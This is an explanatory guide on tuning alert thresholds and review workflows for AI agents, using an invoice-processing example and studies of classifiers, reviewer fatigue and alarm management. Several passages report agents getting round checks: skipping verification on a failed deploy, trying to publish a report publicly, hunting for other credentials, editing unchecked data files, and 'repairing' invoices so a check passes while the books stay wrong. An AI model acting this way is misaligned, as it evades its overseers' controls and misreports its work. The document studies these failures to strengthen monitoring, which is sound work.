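Many checks give each step a risk score and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the team sets. A simple assertion can have a threshold too, such as the number of cents by which invoice lines may differ from the total. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The best setting depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms do, and also on how many alerts people will answer, which the standard formula leaves out.

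### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a step contains an error, M the cost of missing an error and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, if correct decisions cost nothing. Alerting is therefore cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/51, or about 2%, if a miss is 50 times as bad.

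The earlier rule for when a clerk should check an alert is a version of this one, where F is the cost of checking and F + M is the saving from catching an error. It gave a threshold of 0.5% for a €300 error and 10% for a €15 error, so one agent can need several thresholds.

The threshold is the lowest probability of a real error at which an alert is still worth raising, not the average probability across all alerts. With a threshold of 2%, the weakest alerts are false 98% of the time, but the same queue may contain alerts that are almost certainly real.

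The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. About 2% of the steps with a score of 2% must contain an error. A score that only ranks steps by risk isn't enough. Models' stated confidence can be far off. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems that audited patient records. When the agents concluded that a case was medically ambiguous, they were 80% confident on average but right only 34% of the time. When they answered "yes" to the audit question, they were 89% confident and right 86% of the time.

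A team without calibrated scores can try each possible threshold on labelled past steps and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

A threshold can become almost pointless when missing a dangerous action is penalized far more heavily than a false alarm. Turan set the penalty for allowing a coding agent's worst actions at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. The test contained 42 safe actions and 31 that the guard should have blocked. Letting one of those 31 through added 49 points to the total, while sparing the reviewer all 42 safe actions removed only 42. But two-thirds of the actions in this test were risky. In ordinary work, where nearly every action is safe, the same penalties could justify sending far fewer to a person.

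### When people don't answer every alert

The cost rule assumes that someone answers every alert. Suppose the invoice company adds a check that scores each step's risk from 0 to 100. Over ten working days, the agent makes 100 errors in 100,000 steps. A miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The company compares a loose threshold with a strict one. The response rates in the table are illustrative.

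| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that raise an alert | 95 | 70 |
| False alarms | 800 | 30 |
| Cost if staff answer every alert | 1,050 | 1,530 |
| Share of alerts that staff answer | 16% | 95% |
| Alerts that staff answer | 143 | 95 |
| Errors that staff catch | about 15 | about 66 |
| Cost at these response rates | about 4,370 | about 1,700 |

Losses are in units of one false alarm, and a false alarm counts as a loss only if someone answers it. If staff answer every alert, the loose threshold has the smaller loss, but at the response rates in the table, its loss is more than twice that of the strict one. The loose threshold catches more errors only if staff answer at least 70% of its alerts.

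The 16% comes from an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which students could not check their alarms. Clerks who can open the invoice would probably answer more alarms than the students did. The 95% is a guess based on the same experiment.

With the loose threshold, staff open 143 alerts rather than 95 but catch fewer errors, because they choose which alerts to open at random. If they opened the 143 highest-scoring alerts instead, they would open all 100 alerts from the strict threshold and catch at least 70 errors. Sorting the queue by score could therefore avoid most of the harm from a loose threshold, provided that staff work from the top.

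The example also shows that the cost rule should account for how each additional alert changes the threshold by making people less likely to answer the others. A low response rate doesn't change the threshold by itself, because it reduces the benefit of an alert and the harm from a false alarm by the same proportion.

Between the strict and loose thresholds, the response rate falls by an average of about 0.1 percentage points per added alert. With 70 real errors in the queue, each added alert therefore means about 0.07 fewer errors caught. A new alert that people answer 95% of the time needs about a 7% chance of being real to make up for that loss. Including the cost of false alarms raises the threshold to about 9%, compared with 2% under the original rule. These figures depend on the invented response rates, but any team whose staff answer a smaller share of alerts as the queue grows should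 set its threshold higher than the cost rule suggests.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan modelled a reviewer who works perfectly up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse. If ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 80% at the 35th and 20% at the 65th, and then stays at 20%.

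Turan applied this formula to the 125 coding-agent actions, using risk scores from fixed rules and an LLM. A dangerous action gets through if its score is below the threshold or if the tired reviewer approves it. The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to the reviewer, and the table compares the best rate with sending every action.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
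|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. By the formula, those 80 reviews are worth about 52 perfect ones, and reviewing the other 45 would add only nine more. Most of the harm from sending all 125 comes from safe actions that use up the reviewer's best attention before a dangerous one arrives.

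The best threshold depends as much on the accuracy of the risk score as on reviewer fatigue. If the score didn't separate safe actions from dangerous ones, sending every action to the reviewer would still be the best policy on average, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous ones. A team with a poor risk score can't expect to improve safety just by raising its threshold.

These results come from a simulation, and Turan says their shape follows from the assumed decline. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The modeled reviewer never takes a break and tires equally from true and false alerts, but the cry-wolf effect would make false alerts more harmful than the model assumes. The model gives good reason to doubt that more review is always safer, but it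 doesn't justify adopting its 64% figure in practice.

### Setting the threshold from a review budget

A team that doesn't know how its staff's attention declines can start with the number of alerts the staff can examine properly. It then ranks alerts by risk and sends the riskiest, up to that number. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) similarly adapts Elkan's threshold to a limited resource.

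If the invoice clerk has two and a half hours a day for alerts and each takes three minutes, the clerk can review 50 a day. Alerts should be ranked by cost as well as probability. An alert with a 3% chance of saving €300 is worth €9, while one with a 20% chance of saving €15 is worth €3.

A day's alerts can't be ranked until the day is over. To send alerts as they occur, the company needs a fixed threshold based on past volumes, and it should leave room for busy days. If the threshold lets through an average of 50 alerts a day, the clerk will receive more than 50 on nearly half of all days. With an average of 39, that falls to about 4% of days. These figures assume that alerts occur independently, but real alerts probably cluster, which would make very busy days more common.

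The team also needs to decide in advance what happens on those days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The invoice company could hold the affected payments until the next day rather than let the extra alerts expire, which would amount to raising the threshold without telling anyone.

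A budget can also be too small or too large, and the cost rule helps detect both. If the 51st alert has a 3% chance of saving €300, the company is giving up an average of €9 to save €1.50 of the clerk's time and should pay for more review. If the 30th alert has only a 0.1% chance, reviewing it saves an average of 30 cents, less than the €1.50 of the clerk's time, so the clerk should stop before reaching it, even with time left.

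### Sharing cases between software and several reviewers

A fixed threshold doesn't account for differences in skill between reviewers, or for differences between a reviewer's first case of the day and the hundredth. Researchers on "learning to defer" train software to decide which cases a person should handle instead of a model, and recent methods account for both kinds of difference.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that counts how many cases a person has handled. FALCON uses that count and the content of each new case to decide whether to defer to the person, while keeping their total workload within a set range. The simulated person's performance improves during a short warm-up, then declines slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again towards a minimum.

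In one test, each session contained 200 photographs to sort into 100 categories. The image model was right 65% of the time. The simulated expert's accuracy started between 70% and 90%, peaked between 80% and 100%, and could fall to between 40% and 50%. The expert was therefore the better choice early in a session, but often not at the end. FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four sets of images, whatever share of the work went to the expert.

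This shows that tracking fatigue helps when fatigue follows roughly the assumed pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested other rates of decline, but they did not test real people. Their simulated expert also classifies images instead of answering alerts, so the experiment does not include a cry-wolf effect. An invoice team could apply the idea by raising the threshold as the clerk works through the queue and lowering it again after a break.

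*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that accounts for differences between reviewers when assigning fraud alerts on bank account applications. A model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a particular case correctly. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's capacity. Training gives more weight to expensive mistakes.

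Assigning the batch as a whole matters because sending each case to whoever is most likely to get it right could send everything to the best analyst. Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts and a classifier. It reduced the penalty for mistakes by 8.4% on average. In one typical setting, the penalty was 3.40 units per 100 cases, compared with 3.63 for an earlier deferral method and 4.0 for random assignment. DeCCaF was clearly better in five of six settings. In the sixth, where false alarms carried the smallest penalty and the first-stage model raised fewer alerts, it did no better than random assignment.

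The gains are modest for a system that needs thousands of past decisions per analyst, so a small team should probably get its threshold right first. The system may also give the hardest cases to the best analyst, who then appears to make more mistakes than the others. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that they can be compared fairly.

### Why equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review

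How much review an agent needs depends on whether its risk score identifies its mistakes, which can't be judged from accuracy alone. Chatrath and colleagues gave each system 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. The system answered each question with a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. A human reviewed verdicts below a confidence threshold, with the goal that at least 76% of all final verdicts would be correct.

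GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on the cases used to set the thresholds (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach the goal, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the correct one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half.

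The reliability of the whole system is:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right. Sonnet 5's system accepted a larger share of verdicts without review than GPT-5.4's (70.4% against 60.8%), and a larger share of those were correct (about 84% against about 78%).

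The size of the gap is less certain. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted serious mistakes in how the agent reached its verdict, the two systems needed review of 41.6% and 46.9% of cases, a much smaller difference. The threshold can also only fall between confidence values that a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the goal. A team should therefore look at how many different confidence values its check produces before relying on fine adjustments to the threshold.

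No people reviewed cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, however many cases the reviewers received. GPT-5.4's threshold would still have met the goal with h as low as 80.5%, and Sonnet 5's with h as low as 67.7%. If reviewers get worse as their workload grows, an agent that needs more review depends more on reviewers and also makes them worse at reviewing.

### Choosing and testing a threshold

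Setting the threshold starts with labeling past steps as correct or wrong, including steps that raised no alert. Because a random sample would contain few errors, Jarmak recommends sampling more heavily from the rare groups and then reweighting the results. For example, the invoice company could label every high-scoring step from one day and 300 of the 9,000 lowest-scoring ones. Each of those 300 represents 30 steps, so one error among them suggests about 30 in the whole group. A single error is weak evidence, but it would be a reason to label more steps.

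Labels should mark the step where an error began, not the step where someone noticed it. Otherwise, a check that fires at the true source will count as a false alarm. People often label too late. Wang and colleagues had an LLM trace errors in 88 failed runs. In 37 of them, it placed the origin before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive.

The next step is to calculate the results at a range of thresholds. This table extends the invoice example, with invented figures for ten working days. The fifth column shows how many of the alerts that each row adds to the row above are real.

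| Alert at a score of | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share of added alerts that are real | Cost if staff answer every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 0.03% | 10 | – | 1,530 |
| 60 | 18% | 0.1% | 18 | 15% | 1,000 |
| 40 | 10% | 0.3% | 39 | 4% | 800 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.8% | 90 | 1% | 1,050 |

The team should plot the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold. On a shared scale, a false alarm rate of 0.8% looks negligible beside a miss rate of 30%, so it helps to also plot the number of false alarms per day.

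The cost is lowest with the threshold at a score of 40. Lowering it to 20 adds alerts that are real only 1% of the time, below the 2% that the cost rule requires. A threshold of 40 produces 39 alerts a day, which is within the clerk's limit of 50. If the clerk had only an hour a day, enough for 20 alerts, the company would have to raise the threshold to 60 and accept more misses, or pay for more of the clerk's time.

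The last task is to test the chosen threshold on agent steps that weren't used to choose it, because the threshold that looks best on one sample usually does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues chose their thresholds on 375 cases and tested them, unchanged, on the other 375. When choosing, they also aimed five percentage points above each goal. With this margin, 95% of the thresholds passed the second test, compared with 46% without it. If a threshold fails and the team adjusts it, the next test needs fresh cases, because the old ones were used to adjust the threshold.

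### How many labelled steps are enough?

Seeing no false alarms in a small sample is weak evidence that a check's false alarm rate is low. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 correct steps is (1 − f)^300, which is about 5% when f = 1%. A team that sees none can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean 100 false alerts a day at 10,000 steps a day. A check with a rate of 0.3% would raise 30 false alerts a day at that volume, but it would raise none in the 300-step test 41% of the time.

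The company can measure false alarms on a larger scale with little labeling. It can run the check for a day without sending alerts, then label only the steps the check flagged. Nearly all of the day's 10,000 steps are correct, so the number of false alarms divided by 10,000 is a good estimate of the false alarm rate for that day's work.

The hit rate is harder to measure because it requires finding errors that raised no alert. If a check catches 18 of 20 known errors, its measured hit rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%. The better invoice model makes only ten errors a day, so collecting 100 real errors would take ten days even if the company found them all. Planting errors in copies of old runs is faster, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

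These calculations also assume that the steps are independent. Six runs of the invoice agent contain 300 steps, but if all six invoices come from one supplier, they provide little evidence about invoices from other suppliers. The sample should cover many runs and suppliers, and all the steps from one run should go into the same set, either the one used to choose the threshold or the one used to test it.

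A threshold can also become too low when the agent improves. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, a score that used to mean a 2% chance of error now means about 0.2%, so the company would have to recalibrate the score or raise the threshold.

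## Which alerts can the workflow settle without a person?

Before an alert reaches anyone, software can repeat the check, wait for the problem to clear, run a slower second check, send the work back to the agent for repair, or merge alerts that have the same cause. Each step leaves fewer alerts for a person to review, but most can also discard a real error without anyone seeing it.

### Repeating a check and waiting

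Repeating a check helps only if its result can change. An assertion that adds up invoice lines gives the same result every time, but a model may not. *Parallax* (2026) describes a guard that, at its strictest settings, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Some of those blocks came from a model whose results varied between runs, so a second run might have allowed those actions. A second run can also dismiss real errors. If a model flags a certain error 80% of the time, requiring it to flag the error in both of two independent runs lowers that rate to 64%.

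Waiting helps when a condition can end by itself. Industrial plants use a delay timer called an on-delay, which triggers an alarm only if a reading stays past its limit for a set time. *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of an OPC Foundation standard for industrial communication, gives the example of a motor that normally draws a large current for a moment when it starts but needs attention if the surge continues.

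Short-lived alarms can make up most of the total. Hexagon's *SHUT UP! Fixing Chattering and Fleeting Alarms*, by the alarm consultant Bill Hollifield, analyses thousands of activations of a single plant alarm. A 30-second on-delay would have removed more than 96% of them.

Requiring several consecutive samples before an alarm starts or clears reduces false alarms but delays the warning. Adnan, Izadi and Chen calculated both effects for a noisy reading in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (2011). When one sample past the limit started the alarm and one normal sample cleared it, the false alarm rate was 25% and the average delay was 0.2 samples. Requiring four consecutive samples to start or clear the alarm cut the false alarm rate to 2.6% but raised the average delay to five samples. The calculation assumes that the noise in each sample is independent. If a disturbance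 lasted for several samples, the requirement would prevent fewer false alarms.

An on-delay helps the invoice agent when the supplier database stops responding, but not when the agent misreads an amount. If the database stops responding, the software can hold the payment, retry for a minute and alert someone only if the database is still down.

Plants also use deadbands, which set one limit for raising an alarm and a lower one for clearing it. The company could raise an alert when more than 5% of an hour's invoices fail the purchase-order check, and close it only when the share falls below 3%. With a single limit of 5%, the alert would open and close repeatedly whenever the share hovered around that level. Accepting a difference of a few cents on an invoice moves the threshold itself, so it is not a deadband.

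### Shelving and grouping

An off-delay raises an alarm immediately but clears it only after the condition has been absent for a set time, so a string of repeats becomes one long alarm. In Hollifield's example, a one-minute off-delay would have removed 72% of the activations. Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter* warns that if a real problem begins while an earlier false alarm is still open, the operator gets no new signal.

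Shelving silences a particular alarm for a limited time. Under OPC Foundation's *5.8.17 ShelvedStateMachineType*, an operator can shelve an alarm for a fixed period or until its condition next clears. The system can set a maximum period, and the alarm returns automatically when time runs out. If it is unclear after a restart whether an alarm was shelved, the system must treat it as not shelved. Systems that keep an audit trail record every use of shelving.

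The clerk could shelve the name-mismatch alert for Halden Packaging for a week while someone updates the accounts database. The clerk should shelve only that check, and only for that supplier, so that a change to Halden's bank details still raises an alert. The time limit matters because a permanent exception would stay in place after the database had been updated.

Grouping combines alerts that share a cause. If the purchasing database fails for ten minutes, 40 invoices may raise the same alert, and the clerk needs one message that lists all 40. Alerts within a single run can also share a cause. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible a further two-thirds of the run later. An agent that picks the wrong supplier at step 9 could set off the checks on the purchase order, the ledger account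 and the bank details. Software can combine these into one alert that lists the earliest first.

A group can hide an unrelated error, though, such as a misread total on one of the 40 invoices. Once the database is back, the software should rerun the checks on every invoice before it closes the group.

Delaying or shelving an alarm doesn't fix its cause. Hollifield recalls a control room where the sensor for loss of air pressure hung above the exit door, so the alarm sounded whenever someone went out. A 20-second delay would have silenced it, but the proper fix was to move the sensor.

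### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

A slower second check can examine alerts that repetition and waiting won't settle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes in detail one such check, the classifier behind auto mode.

File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to its first stage, where a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a single yes or no on whether to block. If the answer is yes, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. This reasoning takes more time and money, so Anthropic uses it only for actions that the first stage has flagged.

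Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They do not see the agent's explanations, which could talk them into approving something, or the output of its tools, which could contain hostile instructions. Anthropic reports these results:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by agents of Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
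| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. For instance, after a login failed, one agent began searching for other credentials.

If nearly all of the 10,000 actions were harmless, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of them and the full pipeline about 40. The second stage therefore released about 95% of the false alarms. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

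The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the first stage's 6.6% is about 2% to 17%. The two intervals overlap, and the size of the increase is uncertain. But the second stage certainly adds misses, because it can release an action but never block one that the first stage allowed.

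The 52 actions also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried different instructions to correct this but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

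The rates also depend heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%). These requests were much harder than ordinary work, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's figures, but a team cannot assume either set of rates will apply to its own agent.

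Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the change. Among the test attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

### What a false block costs

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

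Anthropic's rule makes false alarms much less disruptive. If every block stopped the run, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would end 18% of flawless 50-action runs early. Under the rule, a false block usually leads to just one retry, which averages 0.2 retries per run. If each new attempt after a false block has a one-in-five chance of another, only 4% of false blocks lead to three in a row, and about one flawless run in 125 needs a person's attention.

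The limit on total blocks will still interrupt very long sessions. An agent that takes 5,000 checked actions would be falsely blocked 20 times on average, even if it did nothing wrong.

Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the classifier. Suppose an agent keeps trying to reach the same harmful result in different ways, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each attempt. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the first three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The figure would probably be lower in practice, because a real classifier would sometimes give similar attempts the same verdict. Still, limiting retries helps with safety as well as saving time.

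In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit, because there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. This avoids losing a night's work to a false alarm, but a company running agents overnight needs another way to find out that a step did not run.

If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. If a second check for invoices crashes, the workflow should likewise keep the alert open, because otherwise it would approve every flagged invoice during an outage.

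### Giving the second check better evidence

Both of Anthropic's stages judge the same text. A second check can do better if it looks at new evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A model then decides whether those changes fit the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise the system restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

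The text of a command often doesn't show its effect. A command that clears old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on a script that the project supplies. The researchers wrote 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and the same command.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
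|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver a command's predicted effects prevented harm but did not reduce false alarms, apparently because the approver was still unsure what the command would do. Showing the observed effects removed nearly all of the false alarms, but added about half a second to each command the approver allowed.

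The reason Caper gave for blocking an action also helped the agent. In one task, Caper blocked a deployment tool that would have overwritten a source file, and the agent then copied the files itself and finished safely. Agents completed 61% of the dangerous tasks safely with Caper, compared with 23% with another system that showed them the changes afterwards and left them to undo any damage.

This approach works for actions that software can reverse, which excludes bank transfers. The invoice agent could instead prepare the payment as a draft, and the second check could compare it with the original invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record.

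Programmers have tested similar second checks on warnings about bugs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a model set up each suspected bug for a program-analysis tool to examine. With GPT-5.5, this removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 real bugs, though with a sample of 40, the true loss rate could be as high as about 7%. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested methods on 433 warnings from the technology company Tencent. The best method, which also combined a model with program analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and recognised most of the real bugs.

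### A second check for invoices

Given these results, a good second check could plausibly remove 95% of the invoice agent's false alarms, but it would also remove 10% of its true alerts. The table applies these rates to the company's original model, which makes 100 errors a day. The last column assumes that the agent then settles three-quarters of the remaining alerts, for example by rereading the invoice and correcting a figure.

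| Per day | First check only | With a second check | With agent repair as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts that reach the clerk | 95 | 85.5 | 21 |
| False alerts that reach the clerk | 198 | 10 | 2.5 |
| All alerts that reach the clerk | 293 | 95 | 24 |
| Predictive value | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors that raise no alert or lose it | 5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Clerk's time at three minutes each | 14.7 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.2 hours |

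The second check cuts the clerk's queue from 293 alerts to 24, nine in ten of them real, but it also raises the number of missed errors from 5 a day to about 14. With the better model, which makes 10 errors a day, the second check would leave about 19 alerts, 46% of them real.

If the clerk could examine all 293 alerts properly, the second check would cost more than it saved. It would save 198 reviews, worth about €300 at €1.50 each, but lose 9.5 real alerts, which would cost €2,850 at €300 per error.

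But the clerk has time for only 50 alerts a day. Fifty alerts picked at random from the original queue would contain about 16 real errors. With the second check and agent repair, the clerk can handle all 24 remaining alerts, and the clerk and the agent together can correct up to 85 errors. The second check is useful because it directs the clerk's limited time, so the company should keep the alerts it filters out. It can put them at the bottom of the queue for the clerk to review on quiet days.

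### Errors that become silent again

An alert that software closes may never get another look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) makes this point about security operations centres, where staff watch a company's computers for attacks and most alerts are harmless. If a model wrongly dismisses an alert about a real attack, the attack continues undetected.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a small model that sorted alerts. The model passed on only 2.7 false alarms a day, but also only 30% of the attacks. When it could investigate with tools, it passed on 47% of the attacks and 18.7 false alarms a day.

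A fixed rule let the model close an alert only when its confidence was at least 0.9 and it rated the risk below 0.9. The rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model had closed without it. It caught 6 of the 17 attacks that the model had missed entirely, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, raised the share of false alarms the filter closed from 89% to between 94% and 99%, but the filter also closed more alerts about real attacks. A team that tracked only closed false alarms would have mistaken this for an improvement.

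The remedy is to log every suppressed alert with the reason and have someone audit a random sample. In the invoice example, the second check suppresses about 198 alerts a day, of which 9.5, or 4.8%, are real. A clerk who audits 20 a day would find about one real error. If the filter began suppressing 30% of the true alerts, the clerk would find between two and three a day, and the increase should be noticeable within a week or two.

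The audit takes an hour a day, nearly as long as reviewing the 24 alerts. The company could shorten it by sampling suppressed alerts about large payments more heavily than those about small ones, then reweighting the results. An audit of suppressed alerts cannot find the five errors a day that never raised an alert, so the clerk should also spend some time on invoices that passed every check.

### Repairs that only satisfy the check

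An agent that has to make a check pass can change the wrong thing. If the invoice lines add up to €500 less than the total, the agent should reread the lines. But it could instead lower the total by €500 or add a line called "adjustment", and either change would make the check pass while leaving the books wrong.

Agents at Anthropic have also worked around checks. In one incident, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. In another, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's default rules now block attempts to delete a security test or force it to pass. These incidents don't show how often agents work around checks.

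Agents may do this without intending to evade the classifier. When the agents in Ji and colleagues' study could not find the command they needed, they often edited the underlying data file instead. The classifier does not check these edits, and 51 of the 93 in the study were unsafe. A classifier offers little protection if agents can get the same result in a way it does not check.

Repairs can also leave the original error in place. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed it. The sample excludes runs that a repair saved. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy, and restoring an earlier state would have repeated it.

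If a tenth of the invoice agent's repairs made the check pass without fixing the error, about six real errors a day would slip through on top of the 14.5. The company can reduce this risk by limiting what a repair may change. The agent should be able to reread the invoice and correct the copied lines, but not alter the stated total, the tolerance or the check. The software should then rerun every check, since correcting one field can break another. Jarmak recommends treating a corrected result as a new version, so that the failed original and its verdict stay on record. An auditor can then compare the two versions.

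Repeated attempts can cause further damage. Jarmak warns that unlimited retries add load to a service just when it has the least capacity. Retrying a payment is riskier still, because the agent may pay twice if the first confirmation was lost. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so that the bank recognises a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model rewrites the request each time, so an identifier derived from the request's text may not match. The company should base the identifier on the supplier and invoice number instead. A sensible starting limit would be two repair attempts per alert, and none after the agent has sent a payment.

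### Checks with the same blind spot

A second model may agree with the agent because it makes the same mistake. If both misread an unusual tax rule in the same way, the second model will classify a correct alert as false and suppress it.

Studies disagree about how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to do so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models grading work against written criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model, so passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

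*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This low overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the models err independently. Two judges that each failed on an independent, random 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

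The results may differ because models are most likely to share the errors they are confident about. These errors are also the most dangerous here, since a rule that lets the second check close an alert only when it is confident does not protect against confident mistakes. Comparing more answers will not always help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* shows that when models share an error and remain consistent about it, their answers contain no contradiction for software to detect.

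A company can test its second check for this weakness using the method in *Verification Mirage* (2026). The method gives each model only answers known to be wrong, hides which model wrote them, and compares how often the model accepts its own answers with how often it accepts those of other models. If the invoice company's second check accepts the agent's errors more often than other models' errors, a check from another developer may be worth the extra cost.

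Giving the second check different evidence may help more than using a different model. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer only after it was shown the three passages the answer should have been based on. The invoice company's second check should receive the original invoice, not just the figures the agent copied from it. Checking a total or a tax number may not require a model at all, since a calculation or a database lookup does not make a model's reading errors.

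## Which alerts should reach a person, and how quickly?

An alert should interrupt someone only if that person can do something about the problem and waiting would make it worse. Less urgent problems can wait in a queue, and alerts that call for no action belong in a log. Industrial plants adopted rules like these after accidents in which operators had received far more alarms than they could read. Teams that run agents have an advantage over the plants, because software can often hold an agent's action until someone is free to review it.

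### What control rooms learned

On 24 July 1994, an explosion damaged Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Pumps had kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

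The overload had begun much earlier. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms that lasted five hours. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informational. Nothing distinguished the safety-critical alarms, and the operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

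In 1998, explosions killed two people at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, where operators had routinely ignored alarms. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports that the operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

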